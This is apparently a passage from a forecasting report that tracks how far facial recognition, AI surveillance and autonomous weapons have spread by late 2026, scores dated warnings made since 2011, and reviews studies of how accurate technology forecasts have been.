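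A trial at London railway stations went much worse. By June the rail police had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). By September they had scanned more than 500,000 faces and spent £320,000 without a match leading to an arrest, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). London expanded its use of facial recognition anyway. Poor results in one place evidently don't stop the spread of a technology that police consider a success in another, so forecasters who assume a system must work well everywhere before it spreads will predict its spread too late.

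### Face scans by US immigration agents

American immigration agents adopted face scanning within months. By early February 2026 they had used the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify 100,000 times, according to a WIRED report summarized in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Cameras in London scan that many faces in about a week, but an agent who scans a face has usually already stopped the person, and the result can lead to detention.

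Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) write in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, an opinion piece opposing the app, that agents used it throughout a large operation in Minnesota in early 2026. WIRED found that the app cannot reliably verify who someone is, and 404 Media reported that it misidentified one woman twice.

Local police may come next. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports on an internal document that describes a plan to give a second app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. The app would search hundreds of millions of images to check a person's immigration status. The agencies would need phones, accounts and permission, whereas a weapons program expanding from a few federal users to a thousand local ones would need factories and years of training. The plan is not evidence that local agencies have started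 using the app, so it should not count as use until they do.

### Software that reads messages and records

Computers have searched texts for keywords and joined government files for decades. AI makes more of this possible, and agencies are still connecting their records. According to *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026), court documents from a lawsuit in Maine show that ICE's data on a person can feed into border screening. This bulk use of records does not require a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A language model could also summarize a person's conversations, follow slang in many languages, or answer an official's question about what someone believes.

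Public evidence that governments use language models for surveillance is scarce. In March 2025 *The Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was building a language model from a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian communications. They could not establish whether the army was using it. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to edit sales material and debug code for a tool to monitor Western social media for talk of protests. The users said the tool served Chinese security agencies, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The two cases are evidence that people were trying to build such systems, but not that any was in routine use.

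The projections are based on cost. Suppose each resident of a city of one million writes or says 2,000 words a day that the state can collect. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day can read 120,000 words, so reading everything would take almost 17,000 people. The city's two billion words are about 2.7 billion tokens, the word fragments by which companies bill for language models. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, a model could read all of it for about $270 a day.

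Reading the messages is therefore no longer the obstacle, so warnings such as that of Anthropic's Dario Amodei deserve attention. Collecting them is still difficult where people use encrypted apps or courts demand warrants, but much easier where the state controls the platforms. Errors are also a problem, since a model that wrongly flagged one resident in a thousand would produce a thousand false suspects in this city. A police force that has to justify each stop could not use such a model, but a government that wants to frighten its critics might not care about the errors. Secret services also have good reason to hide such a system, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for street cameras.

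### Bans, courts and the European Union

San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen other American cities followed. Virginia imposed tight limits on local police in 2021 but loosened them the next year. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 but allowed it again for serious crimes in 2022. Its police then received live alerts from a private camera network, although the city's rules did not provide for this. They paused the alerts in 2025, shortly before *The Washington Post* revealed the practice.

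City bans also don't bind the federal government. Minneapolis barred its own police from using facial recognition in 2021, but federal agents were scanning faces there five years later. Opponents have challenged the scans in court and in Congress without stopping them. They have filed a class action in Maine, and Senate Democrats have introduced a bill to bar ICE and the border agency from using facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Mobile Fortify*. Two members of the House held an unofficial hearing on ICE's technology in July 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE’s Capacity for Abuse* (2026).

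License plate readers, which track cars rather than faces, have met more effective local resistance. In the fall of 2026, police in Plymouth unplugged Flock cameras after the council voted to end its contract with the company, according to Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026). Towns can remove equipment that they themselves pay for, but these reversals are small next to the national growth in surveillance.

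British courts first slowed live facial recognition and later supported it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, mainly because the rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Counts by Jacques and Liberty Investigates together imply fewer than 100 deployments nationwide from 2015 through 2022. The judgment was not the only cause of this low number, because the pandemic also emptied the streets and covered faces in those years. Police then rewrote their policies. A court has since found the Metropolitan Police's policy lawful, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

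The UK government now plans a law specifically on police use of facial recognition. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police could use it only where they believe wanted people might be present, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The announcement also praises the investment in more facial recognition vans. Such a law would limit where police deploy the cameras, but it would also remove the legal uncertainty that may have held some forces back.

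The European Union has gone further. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from identifying people live in public spaces by their faces or other biometric features, with three exceptions. Police may still do so to find missing people and victims of certain crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in serious crimes. Each use normally needs approval from a court or an independent authority, and the country must first pass a law that permits it. London's police vans scan everyone on a shopping street for thousands of wanted people, which would be very hard to justify under these exceptions.

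The ban does not cover searches of recorded images, which have separate rules. In October 2026 French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to Crow's Nest. European law has probably delayed live recognition by years, but police have continued to use facial recognition on recorded images. A forecast of facial recognition in Europe would have been right unless it specified that Paris would by now have live recognition vans like London's.

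### The stages reached by late 2026

| Form of surveillance | Stage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Face searches in recorded images | Widespread | 64 countries with facial recognition in Feldstein's 2019 count; 252,798 British searches in 2024 |
| Live facial recognition | Routinely used by Britain; possibly widespread | About one deployment a day in London; Chinese exports |
| Face scans by phone | Routinely used by the United States | 100,000 uses of Mobile Fortify by early 2026 |
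| Automated monitoring of social media | Probably widespread | One of the four kinds of system in Feldstein's index |
| Language models that read private messages in bulk | Available; first use likely but unconfirmed | Reports from Israel and China of systems under development |

Live recognition is the hardest entry to settle. Neither Feldstein's index nor the export data distinguishes between cameras that check faces as people pass and software that searches old footage, and few governments publish records as detailed as London's. China has sold facial recognition so widely that ten countries may well use live recognition routinely, but nobody has published a count that would prove it.

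## Dated warnings since 2011 and how they turned out

The best-known warnings about autonomous weapons predicted less than people tend to remember. Between 2011 and 2018, a defense ministry, a human rights group, thousands of AI researchers and an arms company executive all said roughly when such weapons would arrive. Most of these predictions were about whether the weapons would exist, and those were fairly accurate. None gave a date by which the weapons would be widespread.

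Without fixed rules for interpreting loose wording, a scorer could reach almost any result. In the scores below, "years, not decades" means ten years, "soon" and "the very near future" mean five years, and "a very long way" means more than ten. If a forecast gives a range, the deadline is the end of that range. Only mobile weapons that hunt people count, whether or not they also hunt vehicles. The same rules apply to reassurances, which fail if the event they ruled out happens before the deadline.

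### The original claims

*The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a UK Ministry of Defence note, summarizes expert opinion that artificial intelligence, meaning a machine that thinks about as well as a person, would arrive in 5 to 15 years. It also includes a US Air Force Research Laboratory chart of autonomy levels, with autonomous swarms at the top and a timeline that runs to 2035. The chart uses a definition of autonomy that the ministry did not share. The ministry itself predicted neither AI-based weapons in 5 to 15 years nor autonomous swarms by 2025, though a hasty reader could think it did. Its own most detailed picture of swarms is an imagined operation in the 2030s, in which drones the size of large insects hide in buildings and attack known terrorists once someone authorizes it.

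One forecast in the note is precise enough to score. The ministry expected software to recognize difficult objects, such as one person in a crowd, within two of its five-year planning "epochs" (2011 to 2020). It also expected civilian photography to drive most of the progress. Live facial recognition could pick out a person in a crowd from street cameras well before the end of 2020, and the improvement did come largely from civilian research. However, the ministry had drones in mind, and recognizing a face from a moving aircraft is harder.

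The note had less authority than the ministry's name suggests. Shields explained in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the Royal Air Force's journal, that such notes do not go through the same rigorous checks as formal doctrine. The ministry wrote that the note did not describe a consensus and that much of it would be out of date within about 18 months.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued for banning "killer robots" before any existed. The organization said "some military and robotics experts" predicted that fully autonomous weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years". A news story in The Express Tribune adds the words "even sooner", which means the prediction can't be proved wrong before 2042, since any earlier date would fit it. If the experts meant that development would take at least 20 years, their estimate was too long, because a Ukrainian company had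 a working system within 12.

The most famous warning is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which AI and robotics researchers published that July at a conference in Buenos Aires. It has since gathered more than 34,000 signatures. The letter chiefly argues that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible, "practically if not legally", "within years, not decades". Its example, in the copy hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), is armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria. It does not count cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones as autonomous weapons.

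"Feasible" is a claim about availability, and by July 2025 the quadcopters were more than feasible. The signatories also made two larger predictions without dates. They wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap and ubiquitous. Nobody can score the Kalashnikov prediction without a deadline. In 2018 Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who handled press inquiries for the 2015 letter, organized another letter threatening to boycott the South Korean university KAIST over its new weapons laboratory. That letter also gave no date for what it said would happen if anyone developed autonomous weapons.

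Alvin Wilby's warning sounds the most confident. In November 2017 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence asked four witnesses how likely it was that rogue states or non-state actors would use lethal autonomous or semi-autonomous AI. Wilby, who ran research at the British arm of Thales, called it "an absolute certainty in the very near future", according to the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. He was speaking of "things we would label as having AI" and of attacks "against us". His example was a 2015 attempt to deliver radioactive sand to the Japanese prime minister's office by drone, which a pilot can do without AI. He added that swarms required no "huge inventive step", only resources, time and scale.

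The headline of BBC News' *Terrorists 'certain' to get killer robots, says defence giant* made Wilby's claim much more specific. That version was wrong. By November 2022 armed groups were flying many drones, but there was no confirmed case of a group using one that chose its own targets, against Britain or anyone else. On the loosest reading, his warning had already come true when he gave it, because "things we would label as having AI" could include the automated social media accounts that another witness accused Russia of using during the Brexit campaign.

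*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is the only warning on this list that uses a five-year horizon throughout. Its 26 authors considered technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was "plausible in the next 5 years", meaning by February 2023. They described one person launching many autonomous drones, swarms that use facial recognition to kill particular people in a crowd, and governments that automate the analysis of images and sound to suppress dissent. In one story, police arrest a man at work because a "predictive civil disruption system" has detected his angry posts and his order of smoke bombs.

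However, they wrote that these scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", that some might be technically impossible within five years, and that others might never happen even if possible. Strictly, then, the scenarios can be judged only on whether they became possible. Swarms were plausible enough. The American and Chinese militaries were already testing them in 2017, according to BBC News, and *New Scientist* reported in 2021 that Israel had used one in Gaza, though it is unclear how far those drones chose their own targets. No swarm is confirmed to have hunted people by their faces in those five years. The surveillance scenarios did better. Chinese police were buying facial recognition in response to unrest even before 2018, although the part about reading what people write still has no confirmed case.

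Brundage and colleagues also thought a strong international ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely in the near term because important states opposed it. No such ban existed when their five-year forecast period ended, and none exists now.

### Scores for the warnings

The last four columns give the position at the deadline or, where the deadline has not passed, in late 2026.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Available | First used | Routine in one state | Widespread |
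|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, March 2011 | Human-like AI in 5 to 15 years, on most estimates | March 2026 | Arguably | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| UK Ministry of Defence, March 2011 | Software that finds one person in a crowd | End of 2020 | Yes, from fixed cameras | Yes | Probably, in China | Unclear |
| Human Rights Watch, November 2012 | Autonomous weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years" | 2042 | Yes, by 2024 | Probably | Possibly, in Russia | Not yet |
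| Future of Life Institute letter, July 2015 | Deployment "feasible within years, not decades" | July 2025 | Yes | Probably | Possibly, in Russia | No |
| Wilby, November 2017 | Rogue states or non-state actors will use AI weapons | November 2022 | Unproven | No confirmed case | No | No |
| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | Attacks by autonomous drone swarms are plausible | February 2023 | Partly, in tests | No confirmed case | No | No |
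| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | States automate surveillance to suppress dissent | February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in China | Probably, for images |

Four of the seven claims came true at the stage each author had in mind: the one about finding a person in a crowd, the two about whether autonomous weapons could exist, and the one about automated surveillance. Wilby's claim failed on its natural reading. The claim about swarms was partly right. Whether the claim about human-like AI came true depends on what counts as thinking like a human. When its window closed in March 2026, AI models could do much of the intellectual work the ministry had in mind, but people still disagreed about whether the models think.

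Four of the seven warnings came true, but that share is not a base rate for five-year warnings. Three of the four had almost ten years or longer to come true, and the fourth, on surveillance, described something that had already begun.

### Reassurances

People who expected autonomous weapons to remain remote rarely gave dates either, and their statements attract less attention when they fail.

| Who and when | Reassurance | Deadline | Result |
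|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2011 | Human-like AI is unlikely for about two epochs | End of 2020 | Right |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2011 | Until then, armed drones will need human intervention, except in niche tasks | Arrival of human-like AI | Apparently right for Britain; probably wrong for Russia and Ukraine |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2011 | Unmanned aircraft will gain ground slowly but steadily | 2030 | Pending; too slow for Ukraine |
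| US Defense Department, 2012 | A general bar on the use of autonomous weapons, as campaigners described it | November 2022 | No known breach |
| Gilli and Gilli, 2016 | Drone strikes will not proliferate | None | Wrong within about five years |
| Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 | Machine learning is unlikely to enter deployed weapons soon | 2022 | Unproven at the deadline; wrong soon after |
| Wilby, November 2017 | AI is "a very, very long way" from passing a Turing test | November 2027 | Wrong |
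| McKendrick, November 2017 | Weapons outside human judgment would not be useful | None | Doubtful since 2024 |

The British ministry's second reassurance failed because it was reliable only for careful militaries. The ministry reasoned that an armed drone must be able to tell civilians from fighters and judge whether an attack is proportionate. This would probably take some form of artificial intelligence, so lawful autonomous weapons would have to wait. Russian and Ukrainian developers went ahead with ordinary object recognition and left out the legal judgment.

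Major Kitty McKendrick, a British Army engineer who spoke to the Lords committee in a personal capacity, made a similar assumption. She could not see how a weapon without appropriate human judgment would be militarily useful, and thought this might limit an arms race. An army that is losing its pilots and radio links evidently does have a use for such a weapon. But most militaries still keep a person in charge of each attack, so her argument may explain part of the delay.

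Wilby's reassurance was about machines holding a convincing conversation, which he expected to happen later than it did. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, found that judges picked a language model as the human more often than they picked the real person. Wilby's warning the same afternoon that terrorists would get AI weapons was wrong in the other direction, because he expected it too early. He had told the committee that he was not an AI expert.

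The American commitment is hard to score because it allowed exceptions. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, described the Pentagon's 2012 directive as generally prohibiting the weapons' use for five to ten years, with loopholes. The directive set up a review by senior officials, who could approve exceptions. The United States is not known to have used autonomous weapons that find and attack people in those ten years, but it could have done so without breaking its own rules.

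The table omits Britain's best-known reassurance because it was a statement of policy. In 2011 the ministry said it had "no intention" of developing systems that operate without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons. The same note describes Phalanx guns already defending bases in Afghanistan in fully automatic mode. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor who campaigns for a ban, told the Lords committee that Britain reserved the term "autonomous" for weapons that are aware and show intention, and that it then argued such weapons were unlikely ever to exist. The V2U would not count as autonomous under that definition either, so no event in Ukraine could prove the reassurance wrong.

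After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Royal Air Force wrote in its *RAF Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* that the professional use of drones had developed at a rate "unimaginable 5 years ago". This refers to drones in general, most of which have remote pilots, but it is still good evidence that a well-informed air force underestimated how quickly drone use would grow.

### How the scores change with other thresholds

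Whether the 2015 letter's prediction came true depends on what "years" means. If it means within five years, the deadline was July 2020, a few months after the disputed Kargu-2 attacks in Libya, and the prediction is unproven. A twenty-year limit would make the prediction nearly impossible to get wrong. The result depends as much on the definition of autonomous weapons. The signatories wrote that these weapons "select and engage targets without human intervention", which the radar-hunting Harpy had been doing since the 1990s. Read literally, they predicted something that had already happened, and only their quadcopter example shows what they were worried about.

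Suppose each warning had instead been a prediction that autonomous weapons would be widespread within five years. The deadlines would have been November 2017 for Human Rights Watch, July 2020 for the open letter, November 2022 for Wilby and February 2023 for Brundage and colleagues. All four predictions would have failed, even with a threshold of three users instead of ten, because no state or armed group was clearly using such weapons routinely by early 2023. These failures would not be independent, though, because the five-year periods overlap and all four predictions would have failed for the same reason, which is that hardly anyone fielded these weapons before the war in Ukraine.

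A similar five-year warning about AI surveillance, made in February 2018, would easily have come true. Feldstein found facial recognition in 64 countries the following year, so even a forecast that twenty countries would use it routinely might have been correct. That would be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, since much of the spread had already happened when the warning was made.

Counting terminal guidance as autonomy would make the warnings look more accurate, but there would still be only two clear routine users in 2026. Counting targeting support would improve their record more, because such systems may already be widespread. But a person still orders the strikes that use these systems, and the letter's signatories excluded weapons for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

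Some claims are too vague to test under any threshold. Mike Stone, a former chief information officer at Britain's defense ministry, told the Lords committee that it was "absolutely inevitable" that the technology would reach non-state actors. Brundage and colleagues expected a growing gap between the ease of attacking with robots and the ability to defend against them, but did not say how to measure it. Both claims may well be right, but neither includes a date or number that could prove it wrong.

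### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

Dario Amodei helped to write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* as a researcher at OpenAI. He was running Anthropic by January 2026, when he published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay's main time frame is for the arrival of "powerful AI", which he wrote could be as little as one to two years away but could also take considerably longer. He uses the term for a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once.

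Amodei's warnings about weapons and surveillance describe what a government could do once it had such a system. It could direct millions or billions of armed drones, enough to defeat any army and follow every citizen. It could also read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so openly. Amodei gave no year for any of this, so combining his "one to two years" with his "swarms of drones" produces a forecast he did not make.

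Even the dated part is hard to score. If powerful AI has not arrived by January 2028, Amodei can say he allowed for a longer wait. If it has, the swarm still needs factories, radio links that survive jamming, and a government that wants to build it. Ukraine says it makes 10 million drones a year, so making millions is realistic, but people fly most of them. Surveillance has fewer steps left because current language models can already read a city's messages cheaply. A state that controls its communications platforms would not have to wait for the more capable system Amodei describes.

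The essay could be scored as a five-year warning if it were restated as two questions. By the end of January 2031, will at least ten states or armed groups routinely use autonomous weapons that hunt people, and will at least one government routinely use language models to read most of its residents' private messages? These need separate probabilities because the first requires nine or ten new users, while the second requires one government, which would have strong reasons to hide what it was doing.

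Other recent warnings are no more precise. Robin Geiss of the UN said in October 2026 that AI was "on track" to crowd out human decisions in war, but he named no year. The firmest dates come from governments that want the technology. The Pentagon, for example, aims for more than 200,000 small drones by 2027 and a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October of that year. These are only plans, and defense programs often miss their deadlines. The Pentagon could also meet both goals without fielding any weapon that chooses its own targets.

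The British ministry's 2011 note makes an explicit five-year claim that most later warnings could usefully have copied. The ministry wrote that much of the technology it described either existed in experimental form or would be available within about five years. Because of spending limits, however, it expected no significant new British program before 2030 apart from one planned drone. It therefore gave separate dates for when the technology would be available and when Britain would buy it, almost 15 years apart.

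### Who gives the warnings

Human Rights Watch, whose expertise is in the laws of war, wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. That gave it a motive to make the danger look close, yet it published a range of 20 to 30 years. A longer horizon may help a campaign for a preemptive ban, because diplomats need time to negotiate before anyone has the weapons.

Many signatories of the 2015 letter understood machine vision better than generals did, which helps to explain why they were right about feasibility. Few had experience of how armies test and buy weapons, which matters more for the later stages. The signatories also had a professional interest in keeping their field from being associated with autonomous weapons. Sharkey, who had studied military robots since 2007, knew more about the weapons, but the examples he gave the Lords committee were mostly large prototypes, such as the American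 X-47B jet, the British Taranis and Russia's Armata tank. None of them entered service as an autonomous weapon, and the autonomous weapons that did reach the front were small drones with cheap computers.

Wilby's employer, Thales, sells defenses against drones, so it stood to gain if Parliament took his warning seriously. It also sells drones and other military systems, so his view that a ban on AI weapons was "misguided" suited the company too. These interests don't make him wrong, but his warning would deserve more weight if it had gone against them. The British ministry had mixed incentives because it wanted better drones but also had to reassure the public that people would stay in control.

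Brundage and colleagues were the most varied group. They included AI researchers, specialists in drones and the law of autonomous weapons, and a digital rights advocate. Several worked for institutes that study catastrophic risks. Such institutes attract people who already take those risks seriously, and their funding depends on other people taking them seriously too.

Amodei has inside knowledge of what AI models can do, including some that the public has not seen, so his view on when powerful AI will arrive carries real weight. He has no comparable expertise in drone production or police work. He also has business reasons both to give such warnings and to avoid them. Talk of enormously powerful AI advertises what Anthropic sells, and the limits on chip exports to China that he supports would hold back competitors. But warnings about surveillance and autonomous weapons can lead to regulation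 and drive away government customers.

The sources of these warnings are also less independent of one another than they appear. Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which promoted the 2015 letter and had Sharkey as a spokesman. Amodei co-wrote one warning before writing another. When several sources agree, they may be repeating one argument rather than confirming it separately.

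### Which warnings people remember

Any list of famous warnings is a biased sample. People repeat a warning when events seem to confirm it, and journalists prefer the strongest version, as the BBC did in its headline on Wilby. Suppose experts made 100 dated warnings and 20 came true. If people remember half of those 20 and a tenth of the 80 that failed, they will remember ten successes and eight failures, which makes the success rate look like 56 percent instead of 20 percent.

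People can also remember failed warnings more readily than accurate ones. Viscount Ridley, a member of the Lords committee, recalled "blood-curdling presentations" from 10 or 15 years earlier about how viruses would soon make computing impossible. "That did not happen, did it," he said. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, replied that this was partly because governments and companies had improved their security. A skeptic's list of failed warnings may therefore include some that didn't come true because people acted on them.

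This selection affects reassurances most, because few people quote an official who correctly predicted that little would happen. The eight in the table therefore probably overrepresent memorable mistakes. A fairer test would score every forecast in a complete set, collected without regard to fame or outcome.

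## How accurate technology forecasts have been

Several teams have scored large sets of technology forecasts, including hundreds of obscure ones. The success rates they found range from 14 to 76 percent, mainly because the teams defined success differently and some forecasters addressed much harder questions than others.

### Forecasts of when something would happen

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which began as a project for the Pentagon, is the study most applicable to five-year warnings. It compared forecasts of new technology with what later happened. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. The event therefore had to come 3.5 to 6.5 years after a five-year forecast was made, or 14 to 26 years after a twenty-year forecast.

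According to Kott and Perconti, who reviewed the study before doing their own, about 38 to 39 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded under this rule, compared with only 14 percent of longer-range forecasts.

Unlike an ordinary five-year deadline, the rule counted an event in year two as a failure and an event in year six as a success. The first difference lowers the success rate and the second raises it, so 38 percent is a usable rough estimate of how often predicted events happen by a five-year deadline, but not a direct measurement.

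The company behind the study, then called the Tauri Group, enlarged the sample in 2012. Its analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055, up from 310 in the first round, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Short-range forecasts were again more accurate than longer-range ones, and forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion.

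In both rounds, forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technology did better than the rest, and Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data. But Clingendael's *Technology and Innovation 2020* (2014) points out that, according to many forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s, robots should already have been ubiquitous. A forecaster can correctly predict what a robot will be able to do but not how many people will buy one, so the good record of robotics forecasts probably applies best to the early stages of spread.

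Long-range forecasts did much better in a second study by the same company. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) applied the 30 percent rule to forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The researchers could verify the outcomes of 435 forecasts and analyzed 423, excluding 12 failures with extreme errors. Forecasts about technology succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for population and 18 percent for the economy. The horizon made almost no difference to the success rate, which was 34 percent for ten-year forecasts and 37 percent for those longer than twenty years.

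Two samples scored by the same rule gave success rates of 14 percent and 37 percent for long-range technology forecasts, so the result depends heavily on which documents researchers score. In the 2018 sample, 68 percent of the forecasts in one NASA report succeeded, compared with only 16 percent of those in a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The figure of 38 percent for shorter horizons could also change with a different set of documents.

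### Experts, trends and the direction of error

Most warnings about autonomous weapons are expert opinion, which did badly in Mullins' sample. Only 16 percent of forecasts from expert opinion succeeded, against 48 percent of those that extended a numerical trend. Fye and colleagues had found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and that numerical methods were best at predicting when. The 2018 data do not support the claim about experts, because only a third of their forecasts had come true at all, on time or not, compared with two thirds of the trend forecasts. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, so this may reflect only one group of experts in 1964.

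In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that fewer than half of American predictions from those years had come true or were coming true, and that accuracy was at best weakly related to technical expertise. Predictions that things would stay the same did no better than predictions of change, which is a reason not to trust reassurances more than warnings. But expertise seems to help in some fields. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found that specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons.

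Fye and colleagues and Mullins both report that forecasters were as likely to name a date that was too late as one that was too early. This is weak evidence against discounting warnings as premature, because Mullins could measure the error only for the 236 of the 423 predictions whose events had happened. A few of the other 187 were predictions that some condition would continue, for which lateness means little. But when a predicted new technology never appears, the date was too early by an unknown and possibly very large amount. Leaving out such cases hides most of the excessive optimism.

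A review of a US Army study suggests that its forecasts leaned toward optimism. In 1992 the Army's STAR21 project forecast developments in 104 technical topics about 15 years ahead. Senior Army scientists later sorted the results into five categories for *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21 Report* (Lyons, Chait and Willcox, 2008). The results fell about evenly into four of them: about right, too optimistic, wrong, and missed entirely. Very few forecasts had underestimated progress, and those included computer memory and distributed computing.

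### Forecasts of what would exist

Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed by a given year. They collected 81 statements about ground warfare, nearly all for 2020, from five works published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think tank's report and a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. A statement counted as entirely true if, in any technologically advanced country, a complete system had passed its tests, a company was selling it, or someone was using it in operations, even as an experiment. The statement still counted as entirely true if this had happened long before the forecast year.

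This test is close to the "available" stage of spread, though experimental use in operations could also count as first use. Kott and Perconti chose not to require fielding because it often doesn't happen until there is a war.

Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and each judged only the topics they felt qualified to assess. The average score was 0.76, which is close to a simple success rate because 71 of the 81 statements had a final score of 0 or 1.

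Two of the statements describe weapons like those in the warnings. One, from the 1991 novel, describes a gun that automatically acquires a target and fires. The other, from three of the other works, is that swarms of armed drones or loitering munitions would be able to destroy numerous ground targets. The paper lists both statements without their individual scores. The statement about the gun was arguably already true when the novel came out, because the Phalanx had been firing automatically at sea since 1980. The one about swarms is harder to judge. The American and Chinese militaries were testing swarms by 2017, but the statement is true only if swarms can destroy many targets. A swarm could also satisfy it without being autonomous, because the statement doesn't specify who chooses the targets.

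The test demands little, as the scores for two related predictions show. Six of eight assessors gave full marks to the prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, and seven of nine did so for the prediction of robotic ground vehicles as scouts. Yet Future Combat Systems, the US Army's attempt to equip its brigades with such vehicles, was cancelled in 2009. Kott (2019) wrote in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* that people should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology for that program was decades away. A robot scout could therefore exist by 2020 even though an army equipped with them was still far off.

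### Why 38 percent and 76 percent do not conflict

Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a certain drone would exist in 2020. The horizon is 25 years, so under the 30 percent rule the drone has to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as true and Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure. If it appeared in 2023, the results would be reversed.

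About 36 percent of the 423 forecasts in Mullins' data came true within their predicted windows, but 56 percent had come true by the time the researchers checked. Ignoring timing therefore raises the success rate of the same forecasts by about 20 percentage points, which is about half the gap between 36 and 76 percent.

The difficulty of the questions probably accounts for much of the rest. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000 in a 1967 book. Eight judges rated each innovation on a five-point scale and found about 45 percent of the predictions accurate, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Like Kott and Perconti's assessors, they asked whether something had arrived by a fixed year, so timing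 windows can't explain why their figure is so much lower than 76 percent. Kahn and Wiener had made bolder predictions, such as human hibernation for months and mining with nuclear explosives.

Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, scored the same list and got a similar result. He found that 49 percent of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close. Counting those close calls as correct would raise the accuracy to about 74 percent. Hines had earlier rated forecasts by himself and his colleagues about 67 percent accurate, perhaps because people grade their own predictions more kindly.

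Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true. If so, they were hugely overconfident, since slightly less than half of the estimates did.

### Information and physical technologies

Forecasts about information technology were the most accurate in several of these studies. Albright reports that about 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's sample, the 38 statements about sensors, command systems, cyberattacks and electronic warfare had an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, or about 3.5 percent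 if half-true statements count as failures.

Albright's explanation is that steady trends in computing were already visible in 1967. Equipment could do more each year and cost less, so a forecaster could extend the trend and ask what would become possible. NIST's published error rates for facial recognition later followed a similar trend. There is no comparable public record of how often autonomous weapons recognize the right target in combat.

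The gap in Kott and Perconti's data may also be partly due to how easy the statements were. One information statement, from the end of the 1990s, was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Some of the physical statements contradicted each other. One was that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, and another was that a combat aircraft would shoot down its opponents with a laser. A second contradictory pair concerned electromagnetic guns. At least two of the 43 physical statements therefore had to be wrong, but excluding those two would raise the physical average only to about 0.68, so contradictions explain little of the gap.

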